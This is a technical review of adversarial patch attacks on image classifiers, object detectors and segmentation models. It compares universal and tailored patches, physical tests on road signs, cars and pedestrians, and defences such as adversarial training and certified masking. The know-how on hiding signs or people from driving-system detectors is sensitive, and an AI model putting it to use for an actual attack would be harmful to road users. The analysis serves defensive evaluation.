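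The paper reports conflicting median query counts for two detectors. For YOLOv5, the median is 1,079 in one table but 49 in the text and in another table. For Faster R-CNN, the medians are 177 and 8. Each larger figure is 22 times the smaller one, plus one (22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079, and 22 × 8 + 1 = 177), so the smaller figures almost certainly count rounds of the search, with 22 queries in each. For YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, the median is 290 in both tables. If that number also counts rounds, the attack took about 6,400 queries.

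| Attack and model | Patch made for | Model returns | Example images | Queries per patch | Share of image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | one class | label | 100 | 50,000 | 4.79% | over 50% on 25 of 90 pairs |
| same, ResNet50, road signs | one class | label | 50 | 25,000 | 4.79% | over 50% on 49 of 200 pairs |
| same, online services | one class | label | 10 | 240 | 4.79% | 74% average on ten pairs |
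| PatchBandit, YOLOv5 | one image | scores | 1 | 1,079 | 8.32% | 77.5% |
| same, Faster R-CNN | one image | scores | 1 | 177 | 0.92% | 89.7% |
| same, YOLOS | one image | scores | 1 | 290 or about 6,400 | 8.32% | 59.1% |

(The PatchBandit figures for queries and area are medians.)

The two attacks had very different tasks. HardBeat had to produce a chosen wrong label on new images of a class, using only the model's predicted labels. PatchBandit only had to suppress the original label on the image it was optimising, and it could use the model's scores. Some of its patches may also have worked by covering the object, since the search favours positions near objects. The Faster R-CNN result is also doubtful because the paper gives a confidence drop of only 0.075 for that detector, although every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

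A better estimate of the break-even point comes from the same paper, which compares PatchBandit's 49 queries with about 110,000 for an earlier universal patch and concludes that tailoring takes over three orders of magnitude fewer. At 1,079 queries per tailored patch, an attacker could tailor patches to about 100 images with the queries needed for one universal patch. The estimate is rough because the universal patch attacked a different detector, Tiny-YOLOv3, and its success was measured as a drop in average precision.

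Tailoring the size of a patch reduces the area it covers but takes more queries. On YOLOv5, patches with a fixed width of 160 pixels covered 14.79% of the image and succeeded on 71.1% of images, with a median of 133 queries. The adaptive patches succeeded more often with just over half the area, but took eight times as many queries. When the search also had to handle simulated changes in view, the median rose to 1,582 queries, while the success rate stayed about the same.

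A small print test suggests that such a patch loses some of its effect on other objects. The researchers put a patch made for one bottle on that bottle and on two others. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle "chair" from one position and "tvmonitor" from another. It still labelled the other two "bottle", though it drew the box in the wrong place.

### Paying once and adapting cheaply

Between a fully shared patch and a fully tailored one, an attacker can pay once for a common part and then adapt it to each victim. The total cost for N victims is

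total cost = S + N·u

where S is the cost of the common part and u the cost of adapting it to one victim. A fully tailored attack has no common part, so S is 0. For a patch shared without changes, u is 0.

| Scheme | What victims or views share | What is tailored | Work for each victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, chosen position | the pattern | its place in the image | one run of a separate vision model |
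| Patches switched with the camera | a pattern for each range of angles | the pattern on display | screens, and a way to locate the camera |
| Patch generator | the network that makes patches | pattern and position | one run of the network |

### A fixed pattern in a chosen position

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took the universal patches of Pintor and colleagues and changed only their placement. They used a segmentation model to estimate whether each pixel belongs to an object or to the background, then placed the patch over the pixels most likely to belong to an object. This requires no queries to the model under attack.

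For comparison, they tried random positions and a fixed position, chosen as the best of four offsets from the centre. They also tested patches across a dense grid of positions on PatchMap, their benchmark, to measure how often at least one position fools the model. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 for two patches that cover about 5% of the image.

| Patch | Fixed position | Random position | Guided position | Best position found for each image |
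|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate" | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar" | 27% | 32% | 36% | 94% |

Kimhi and colleagues report that guided positions gain 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement. The 13 points are the average gain over fixed placement for the "plate" patch on four ordinary classifiers. Over random placement, the gains in their detailed results are only 2 to 7 points for patches 25 or 50 pixels wide. With a 10-pixel patch on ResNet-18, the gain was 9 points, from 18% to 27%. Random placement is the better baseline because fixed placement did worse in almost every test.

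The last column suggests that the guided method captures only a small part of what a good position can add. But finding the best position means trying thousands on each image, which takes thousands of queries if each trial needs one. With so many trials, some patches may also succeed by covering a crucial detail. Even when Kimhi and colleagues shrank them to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the patches still fooled the model at some position on about 70% of images. Repeating the search with blank patches would show how much the pattern contributes.

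### Switching patches as the camera moves

A patch on a screen can change with the camera's position. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a parked car to hide it from YOLOv2. They divided the camera's path into ranges of angles and optimised one patch for each range. The screens switched patches when the camera entered the next range.

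Success here is the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 didn't report a car. The table gives the best result among three loss functions.

| Patches for the range | Camera behind the car | Camera at its side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 3 | 64% | not tested |
| 4 | 52% | not tested |

Using two patches instead of one raised the best success rate from behind by 7 points, but the effect depended on the loss function. Success rose from 62% to 81% with one loss but fell from 74% to 68% with the loss that had worked best for a single patch. An attacker would have to find the right loss for each number of patches.

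The inequality rules out such drops when the searches find the best patches and the test uses the same frames. Hoory and colleagues had 471 training frames in total, so each further split left fewer frames per patch, which may have made the patches less reliable on new video. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fall from 90% to 12% at the side, where the second search may have failed.

To cover a quarter circle around the car, they combined one patch for the side with two for the back and reached 80%. The same patches, optimised on a Hyundai, hid a Fiat in 71% of frames and a Toyota in 51%. Patches fitted to one car therefore kept much of their effect on others, especially on the Fiat, which resembled the Hyundai in shape and colour.

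This kind of tailoring needs a lot of equipment and labour. The researchers used 28- and 32-inch screens and a small computer, and marked the screen corners by hand in every training frame. They also switched the patches by hand, whereas a real attacker would need a device to track the camera. All the results above come from an underground car park. In sunlight, the best success rate over the quarter circle was 23.2%, partly because of reflections on the screens.

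### A generator that makes a patch for each image

In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) train a neural network that takes an image and outputs a patch's pattern and position. During training, the attacker pastes the patch into the image, runs the target classifier on it and uses the classifier's gradients to improve the network. After training, the attacker makes a patch for each new image by running the network once instead of doing a search.

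The generator took 2.76 seconds to make patches for 470 photographs of faces. A gradient search with 50 steps per image took 108 seconds. A method that first tries many positions with a plain grey square and then optimises the pattern took 249 seconds.

These times leave out the training. The generator trained on 3,178 face images 30 times each, which took about 95,000 passes through the classifier. A 50-step search uses 50 passes per image, so the generator needs fewer passes overall only after about 1,900 images, or more if running the generator is also counted. For the 470 test images, searching directly would have taken only 23,500 passes. The attacker also has to tune the training. With one poorly chosen setting, the generator placed its patches in the corners of the images, and success fell from 88% to 16%.

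The generator's patches also often succeeded more than those found by separate searches. With patches covering 2% of the image, the generator fooled the face classifier 76.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the method that starts with a grey square. On road signs, the rates were 64.1% and 63.0%, a difference that means little because the test set had only 40 stop signs. Where the generator did clearly better, the separate searches must have failed to find the most effective patches.

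Li and Ji did not test a single shared pattern made by the same method, so their results don't show how much tailoring the pattern helps. They do show how much tailoring the position helps. On faces, with patches covering 2% of the image, they compared three ways of placing a generated pattern:

| Position | Success |
|---|---|
| Random | 58.8% |
| Best of 25 fixed positions | 73.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 76.4% |

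Choosing a position for each image gained 17.6 points over random placement, but using a single good position near the eyes for all images gained 15.1 of those points. The photographs were cropped to the face, so the eyes were in roughly the same place in every image. Stop signs also share a layout, so choosing a position for each sign may add little once the attacker has found a good one for the class.

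## What an attacker who picks one object can do

An attacker who wants cars to miss the stop sign at one junction knows the sign and its surroundings, but not the exact view a passing camera will have. Neither test in REAP matches this attacker, because the per-class test doesn't use knowledge of the specific sign and the per-instance test assumes the exact view is known in advance. Experiments closer to the real situation suggest that the view matters a great deal. Patches made for one view do almost nothing from other views, and even patches designed for changes of view worked in only 45% of photographs in a 2026 test on seven real objects.

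### What the attacker knows

| | Per-class test | Targeted adversary | Per-instance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sign | only its class | yes | yes |
| What surrounds it | no | yes | yes |
| Where cameras will be | no | roughly, from the road layout | exactly |
| Lighting | no | roughly | exactly |
| The model | yes, in REAP | perhaps | yes, in REAP |

Hingun and colleagues include the per-instance attack as a theoretical upper bound on attack success, since an attacker who knows the exact pose and lighting should do at least as well as one who doesn't. But their search was too short to find the best patches, so an attacker without that knowledge could still beat the success rates they measured.

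The per-class result is a more dependable lower bound, because an attacker who has picked a sign can always use the class patch on it. On the defended Faster R-CNN, that lower bound was 5.1%, averaged over signs.

An average over signs is also a poor guide to how well a patch works on any particular sign. On that detector, the class patch succeeded on 15.9% of squares and 2.0% of octagons, and an attacker who has already picked a stop sign can't switch to an easier shape.

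### One patch seen from many places

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested patches under conditions close to those of a targeted attacker. They used seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. For each object, they made a patch from a single view, using EoT to prepare it for other views, then printed the patch and attached it. They took about 305 photos of each object from many positions. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave the label they had chosen in advance.

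They also tried two ways of predicting the results. In one, they pasted a transformed copy of the patch onto an image of the object. In the other, they built a 3D model of the scene from ordinary photographs, attached the patch to the object's surface in the model, and rendered it from each camera position.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by 3D model |
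|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
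| All | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At close range, success fell from 63% head-on to almost nothing at steep angles. But between 1 and 3 metres, steep angles gave the highest success rate of all, which is hard to explain by geometry. The seven objects may not appear equally often in each row, so a few easy ones could have raised that figure.

Pasting predicted 60% success in the steep close-up views, where the real patch nearly always failed. REAP fits each patch to the sign's outline in the photograph, which should avoid most of this error. The 3D model was much more accurate up close, but beyond 3 metres it overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement between the model and the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

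The next experiment used 3D models of 59 scenes with everyday objects to test which ways of preparing a patch make it more effective. Patches made without expectation over transformation (EoT) had almost no effect away from the original view. Simulating changes of position, angle and size during optimisation restored most of the effect, whereas simulating only blur, noise or a poorer camera left success close to zero. Widening the range of simulated views beyond a certain point gave no consistent improvement. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances.

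This is strong evidence that a per-instance test overstates what a targeted adversary can do. Like the patches without EoT, REAP's per-instance patches are made for one exact view, which a real camera would almost never reproduce.

Yuan and Zhang also modelled 28 driving scenes with road signs and tried to make two detectors miss the signs. As the view changed, these patches lost their effect faster than patches on everyday objects did. The loss depended on which way the camera moved, because only one direction turned the sign further away from it. The two detectors also failed in different places, so an attacker can't infer from one view, or one detector, where along a road the patch will work.

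These experiments show how well a patch made for one object keeps working across views. They did not include a class patch, made for all objects of that kind, so they don't show how much better the single-object patch does.

### A patch fitted to one street

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, describe an attacker who wants to disrupt driving at a particular street corner. The attacker knows the position of a billboard there and has pictures of it from many viewpoints. The attack targets semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, pavement, car and so on.

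The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area the model labels correctly by the total area covered by that class in the model's output, the correct labels, or both. It then averages over classes, so 1 is perfect and a stronger attack lowers the score.

Nesti and colleagues first made shared patches on 250 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and tested them on 500 others. They fixed some patches at the centre of the image and made others using EoT with random shifts, scaling and noise. The table gives the mIoU for the largest patches, which covered 8.6% of the image.

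| Model | Random pattern | Patch with EoT | Patch without EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The patches without EoT look much stronger here, because the test puts them exactly where they were during the optimisation.

The researchers then added billboards at three places in one of the towns in CARLA, a driving simulator, and collected 150 training images around each billboard. The scene-specific attack uses the known positions of the camera and the billboard to calculate exactly how the patch appears in each image. To test the finished patch, they put it on the billboard inside the simulator, at a size of 3.75 by 7.5 metres, and collected images from a car placed at random positions nearby.

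| Model and place | Random pattern | Without EoT | With EoT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, place 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet, place 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet, place 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet, place 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet, place 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet, place 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DDRNet, place 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
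| DDRNet, place 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet, place 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Patches made without EoT, which were the strongest in the first experiment, now had hardly more effect than a random pattern. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the scene-specific attack beats EoT in almost all cases. By mIoU, however, it did better in four of the nine cases, tied in four and did slightly worse in one. On average, mIoU was 0.047 lower with the EoT patches than with a random pattern, and 0.057 lower with the scene-specific ones.

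The EoT patches also came from images of the same place, so both attackers knew the scene and only one knew the exact geometry. The small difference between their results therefore doesn't show that tailoring a patch to a place is useless. Testing that would need a patch made for billboards in general, which nobody tried. The advantage of knowing the exact geometry also varied by place. Nesti and colleagues attribute the near-tie at place 3 to the billboard's orientation, which suited the simple shifts and size changes in EoT.

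The measure may also miss damage that a targeted adversary would care about, because an attack that erases only the pavement beside the billboard barely changes an average over the whole scene. In the paper's *Supplementary material* (2022), Nesti and colleagues report that parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the billboard was close to the camera. They consider this a possible safety threat, even though ICNet's mIoU fell by only 0.03 there.

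They lacked the geometric data to carry out the scene-specific attack on a real street, so they photographed 1,000 scenes in their own city, made an EoT patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. The poster changed a sizeable area of ICNet's output around it, but not distant parts of the scene, and the effect shrank as the camera moved away. They give no success rate. A follow-up study by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, also found that the damage often stayed close to the patch.

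In a simpler setting, a printed patch did change the label of a whole object. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch optimised in simulation made a model label a real cylinder as a cube. The researchers photographed ten arrangements of simple shapes from ten views each.

### Knowing the victim's model

A targeted attacker may know the make of the victim's car but not have a copy of its vision model. For segmentation, not having the model can remove nearly all of the patch's effect. At place 1 in the simulator, BiSeNet's mIoU was 0.31 with a scene-specific patch made for BiSeNet. With patches made for ICNet or DDRNet at the same place, it was 0.44, the same as with a random pattern.

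In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) found the same on Cityscapes with seven models. A patch made for BiSeNetV2 lowered that model's mIoU from 0.68 to 0.30, while patches made for the other six models didn't lower it at all. Across all 42 pairings in which a patch was tested on a model it wasn't made for, the largest drop in mIoU was about 0.002, even between small and large versions of the same network.

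Patches against object detectors transfer better. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together also worked on SSD, which was not used in the optimisation. SSD's mAP was 32.08% with this patch and 56.89% with a plain grey one. An attacker may therefore be able to hide a sign from a detector without having the exact model, but probably needs it to corrupt a segmentation map.

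### Recent tests on pedestrians and in traffic

Recent papers on physical patches often report high success without enough detail to check it. For example, the paper on transferable patches for driving shows printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. It reports consistently high success but gives no rates, distances or numbers of trials for these tests.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic experiment. Volunteers wore a printed patch of 24 by 24 centimetres, and the researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (head-on and 30 degrees to either side). They found that the attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and that it was consistently successful head-on and "acceptable" from the sides.

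With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 83% at the 95% confidence level, even if every trial succeeds. We can also learn little about driving from such short distances. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second, so the detector would have had to notice the pedestrian long before. The results are more relevant to an indoor security camera. The August 2026 test of a patched "Speed Limit 35" sign used longer distances, but only up to 4.58 metres and with a single sign.

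Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that the usual measures of attack success exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. A patch can make a detector draw a box around only a person's upper body, or break one box into several small ones. If no box fits the person closely enough, the standard attack success rate (ASR) counts the attack as successful, even though a car would probably still brake for a partly detected pedestrian.

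One group of researchers proposes counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person. By this stricter measure, their patches reached success rates of at most 52% on detectors they weren't made for and 54% on new datasets. The researchers also found that patches made on images about 600 pixels wide often failed on the higher-resolution images typical of driving data, in which pedestrians take up a smaller part of the frame.

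The stricter measure only partly reflects how well an attacker can hide one particular person, because it counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. If a patch hides each of five people with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 41% of images by this measure but hides the attacker's chosen person only 10% of the time. The measure can also understate success in a crowd, because a box around one person may overlap a neighbour whom the detector has missed.

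None of these experiments tested a complete driving system. Yuan and Zhang point out that their results cover only models that use camera images alone, without radar or laser scanning.

### From single frames to a whole drive past

A car sees a sign in many frames, and a patch that works in most of them may still fail to hide the sign. In the classic test on a moving car, by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers for one stop sign produced the chosen label in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Suppose a car stops if it recognises the sign in any one of ten frames. The patch must then work in all ten, and the 84.8% figure alone doesn't determine how likely that is. If the frames were independent, the probability would be 0.848¹⁰, or about 19%. If the patch always worked in either all ten frames or none, the probability would be 84.8%.

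Real frames are not independent, because distance and angle change gradually along the road. In Yuan and Zhang's photographs taken within 15 degrees of head-on, the patch succeeded in about 25% of cases beyond 3 metres and just over 60% closer up. If road signs follow the same pattern at longer distances, a patch is weakest while the car is still far enough away to stop. A car that stores each sign it recognises would then be hard to fool later in the approach.

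Neither Yuan and Zhang nor Yan and colleagues report how often a patch kept working over consecutive frames, which would be the most useful measure for judging an attack on a single sign.

Patch size also matters when comparing old and new results. Hingun and colleagues attribute the high success of earlier physical attacks on stop signs to large patches. The patches in those studies, including a later study of detectors by Eykholt's group, were about as large as REAP's pair of 10-by-20-inch rectangles. Because they covered so much of the sign, we can infer little from their success about how well a small sticker would work.

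### Many signs or one chosen sign

Hingun and colleagues consider the class patch the greater threat because a few designs could work on millions of signs. An attacker with one victim in mind would disagree, since failures elsewhere are of no use to them. Let N be the number of signs with a shared patch, q the chance that the patch works on one of them, and r the chance that a tailored patch works on the chosen sign. If one car passes each sign,

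expected failures with shared patches = N·q

chance of failure at the chosen sign = q with a shared patch, r with a tailored one

On the defended Faster R-CNN, a shared patch caused a failure 5.1% of the time (q) and a tailored patch 16.0% of the time (r). A thousand shared patches would cause about 51 failures. Four shared patches cause more failures on average than one tailored patch, since 4 × 5.1% is 20.4%. On the defended YOLOF, two are enough. Hingun and colleagues are clearly right if the measure is the total number of failures.

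An attacker who targets one sign gains nothing from patches on other signs, and tailoring the patch to the chosen sign triples the chance of success. How much tailoring helps when many cars pass depends on why the patch fails. The patch might work on any sign about one time in twenty, depending on the view, or it might work every time on one sign in twenty and never on the others. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 cars misreads the chosen sign.

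| | Shared patch | Tailored patch |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| 20 cars, each with an independent chance | 65% | 97% |
| 20 cars, with the patch always or never working on this sign | 5.1% | 16.0% |

REAP can't be used to tell these cases apart because each photograph records only one pose, distance and lighting condition, as Yuan and Zhang note. Cars in the same lane follow nearly the same path, so their outcomes are correlated. Differences in lighting and in the cars' cameras reduce that correlation. The expected number of failures over a thousand signs is 51 in either case, so this uncertainty matters much more to an attacker with a single victim.

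A large attack also has to work against many different vision models. If a patch works only on the model it was made for, and one car in ten uses that model, the thousand shared patches cause about 5 failures instead of 51. An attacker who knows the victim's model avoids this loss. A large attack is also easier to notice. Hingun and colleagues point out that even a 10-inch patch is likely to draw attention, and a thousand patches would give people a thousand chances to report the attack, while a single patch only has to stay in place until the victim passes.

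No one has shown that a small patch can reliably hide a chosen sign from a defended detector. The tailored patches in REAP failed on 72% to 97% of signs, even when the attacker knew the exact view in advance.

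## What a defence tested on one kind of patch shows

A defence that withstands the best possible tailored patches also withstands every shared patch of the same size. But a model can resist every shared patch fairly well and still have a different weak spot on each sign. Two broad evaluations from 2025 used only shared patches, so the defences that did well in them could still fail against tailored ones.

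### What carries over from one kind of patch to the other

Let q be the highest failure rate that any single shared patch can cause on a defended model, and r the rate when every sign gets its own best patch. The inequality gives q ≤ r, so if r is 10%, no shared patch can succeed on more than 10% of signs, but if q is 10%, r could be anything from 10% to 100%. Suppose there are ten stop signs, and only one patch fools the model on each, a different patch for each sign. Any shared patch then works on at most one sign in ten, while tailored patches work on all ten.

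Tailored patches can fool a defended model at least as often as a shared patch does. For example, if a shared patch fools the model on 60% of signs, tailored patches can fool it on at least 60%.

In practice nobody knows r. The success rate of any one tailored attack is only a lower bound on r, and a tester would need an upper bound to conclude anything about shared patches.

| Test result | Tailored patches | Shared patches |
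|---|---|---|
| Proof that no patch of this size works | safe | safe |
| Tailored attack succeeds | unsafe | unknown |
| Tailored attack fails | unknown | unknown |
| Shared attack succeeds | unsafe | unsafe |
| Shared attack fails | unknown | unknown, except for that patch |

A failed attack is still some evidence of safety, and it counts for more the harder the tester searched.

### Training against weak attacks

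Weak attacks cause the same problem during adversarial training. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) trained classifiers on small photographs from 200 classes, using patches that covered 14% of the image. It then attacked each classifier with universal patches, using 2,500 steps per search and many settings. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under these attacks.

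| Patches used in training | No patch | Universal patch, search started from noise | Strongest universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| One per image | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| One per batch of 128 images | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| One for all images, updated throughout | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| A library of 1,000 patches | 59% | 56% | 53% |

Universal patches cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, so training on tailored patches had not made it resist the best tailored patches, which are at least as effective as universal ones. The training attack was very weak. It took five steps from random noise, with a step size drawn on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.1. For half of the images, those five steps could change a pixel by at most about 1.6% of its range, so the classifier trained largely on random noise. REAP also trained its detectors on five-step tailored patches, but started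 from patches saved in the previous round.

A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The classifier trained on one evolving patch (fourth row) kept 41% accuracy when the search for a universal patch started from noise, but only 9% when it started from a piece of a photograph. For the classifiers in the second and third rows, only a few settings of the search from noise found strong patches. A random-search attack left those two classifiers with 22.9% and 25.5% accuracy, about four times their accuracy under the strongest patch.

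The library method worked much better. It starts each patch from a training photograph, assigns it a wrong label as its target, and improves it a little whenever training uses it. Training took about two days on one GPU, an hour longer than training on one patch per image. But Metzen and colleagues tested only universal patches. Accuracy under the best tailored patches can't be higher than 53%, and could be far lower.

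### Training on shared noise

Mummadi and colleagues tested their defences against both tailored and universal attacks, using a segmentation model and street scenes from Cityscapes. The attacks added noise to the whole image instead of using patches. Standard adversarial training gives each image its own noise, while their shared version uses one pattern for five images.

The test attack was meant to make the model label the image as a completely different street scene, and counted as successful if at least 95% of the pixels got the intended labels. The table gives the smallest noise strength at which the attack succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 255. Higher numbers mean a more robust model.

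| Training | Tailored noise | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 2.8 | 19.9 |
| One pattern per image | 11 | 62.5 |
| One pattern per five images | 5.9 | 111.7 |

(The 2.8 is an estimate from the reported fourfold increase to 11.)

Shared training appears to give nearly twice the protection of standard training in a test that uses only universal noise, but about half in a test that uses only tailored noise. All these numbers are upper bounds on the models' robustness, since a better attack might succeed with less noise.

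Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because a model trained on shared noise gets little practice with erased features.

The strength of the training noise also differed. Adversarial training minimises

σ · (loss under attack) + (1 − σ) · (loss on unaltered images)

so a larger σ or stronger noise makes the model more robust but usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers chose settings that gave both defended models an mIoU of about 0.45 on unaltered scenes, compared with 0.493 for the undefended model. To reach that level, standard training used noise of strength 8 and shared training used 30. The experiment therefore compares how much robustness each method provides for the same loss of accuracy. It doesn't show what would happen if both trained on equally strong noise.

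On simpler tasks, some protection against universal noise had no drawbacks. The table shows how strong universal noise had to be for a classifier to get 75% of images wrong.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Noise strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no defence | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, no loss of accuracy | about 93% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, some loss | 90% | 44.1 |
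| ImageNet, 200 classes | no defence | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | shared, no loss of accuracy | about 78% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | shared, some loss | 72.74% | 25.6 |

On CIFAR-10, standard training on tailored noise came close, with a required strength only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. Training against tailored attacks protects against universal ones here, as expected from the inequality, but less efficiently than training on shared noise.

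### One training pattern or one per class

Benz and colleagues tried one noise pattern for each class, a middle option between one for each image and one for all images. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a single universal pattern.

| Noise used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| One pattern per image | 83.8% | 82.6% |
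| One pattern for all images | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| One pattern per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Using a pattern for each class instead of a single pattern raised accuracy under attack by 4.5 points and barely lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gain was 1.4 points. Benz and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied training patterns.

The classifier trained on tailored noise ranks last of the three defences, mostly because it was already less accurate on unaltered images. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points. It is also the only one trained to resist tailored noise, which this test didn't include, so a test with tailored noise could easily reverse the ranking.

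Benz and colleagues didn't attack the defended classifiers with one pattern per class either, although they had found such patterns more damaging on undefended ones. A more thorough search for universal noise might also lower the 93.0%. Metzen and colleagues ran a more thorough search, with stronger noise and on other images. A classifier trained on tailored noise kept 21% accuracy and one trained on a single universal pattern kept 17%, which is the opposite order to that in the table.

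### Guarantees for every patch of a given size

A certified defence replaces the search for a strong attack with a proof. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a defence as certified on a photograph x if it returns the same label for every image an attacker could make from x by changing pixels inside one allowed region. These images include those made with the best patch tailored to x and with every per-class and universal patch of the same size, so the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under all these attacks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that such guarantees also hold against future attacks designed to defeat the defence.

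PatchCleanser, a widely used certified defence, gets its guarantee by covering parts of the image with a grid of square masks. The masks are large enough that any allowed patch fits inside at least one of them. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks.

The proof that this works does not depend on how the attacker chose the pattern. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and let M be a mask that hides it. With M in place, the patch cannot affect the classifier, so the classifier gives the right label whatever second mask is added. PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. If all the answers agree, they match the answer under M, so they are right. If they disagree, PatchCleanser checks each minority answer by adding every second mask in turn, and accepts the answer only if it never changes. A wrong answer fails this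 check when the second mask is M. If the right answer is in the minority, the answer under M passes, so if no minority answer passes, the majority answer is right.

The classifier has to recognise objects with large parts hidden, which is hard on road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with patches covering up to 2.4% of the image. Each mask covers 8.8% of the image, so a pair can hide up to 17.6%. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit. With one small, normally trained network, the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

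They then trained the classifier on signs already covered by pairs of these masks. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 test images.

| Training | Unpatched, no defence | Unpatched, with defence | Tailored patches, with defence | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

With mask training, accuracy under the best tailored patches must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. The lower bound is guaranteed, and it also holds for any shared patch of this size. The upper bound comes from a 100-step attack on the classifier without its defence, so an attack on the full system could reduce accuracy further.

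This protection lowers accuracy on unpatched signs by 5.5 points compared with an undefended classifier. It also needs at least 36 runs of the classifier per image, and up to 666 when the predictions on the masked images disagree. The guarantee covers only one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. Even if the sign filled just half of the image, that patch would be less than 5% of the sign, whereas the small patches in REAP covered 6% to 23% of the sign.

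On ordinary photographs, the loss of accuracy can be smaller. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unpatched images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence.

Their own method is much faster because it uses only one round of masks, and they report 75.5% certified. That figure needs caution because of how the method chooses a label. It arranges the masks so that exactly six hide any given patch, and when the answers disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times. As described, this rule could also return a wrong label if the attacker made exactly six of the other answers agree on it.

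A certificate for a clean test image also doesn't establish whether a car's prediction on its current image is reliable, since that image may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's check can't certify a patched image if the patch changes the undefended classifier's prediction. Their alternative uses up to four masks at once and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

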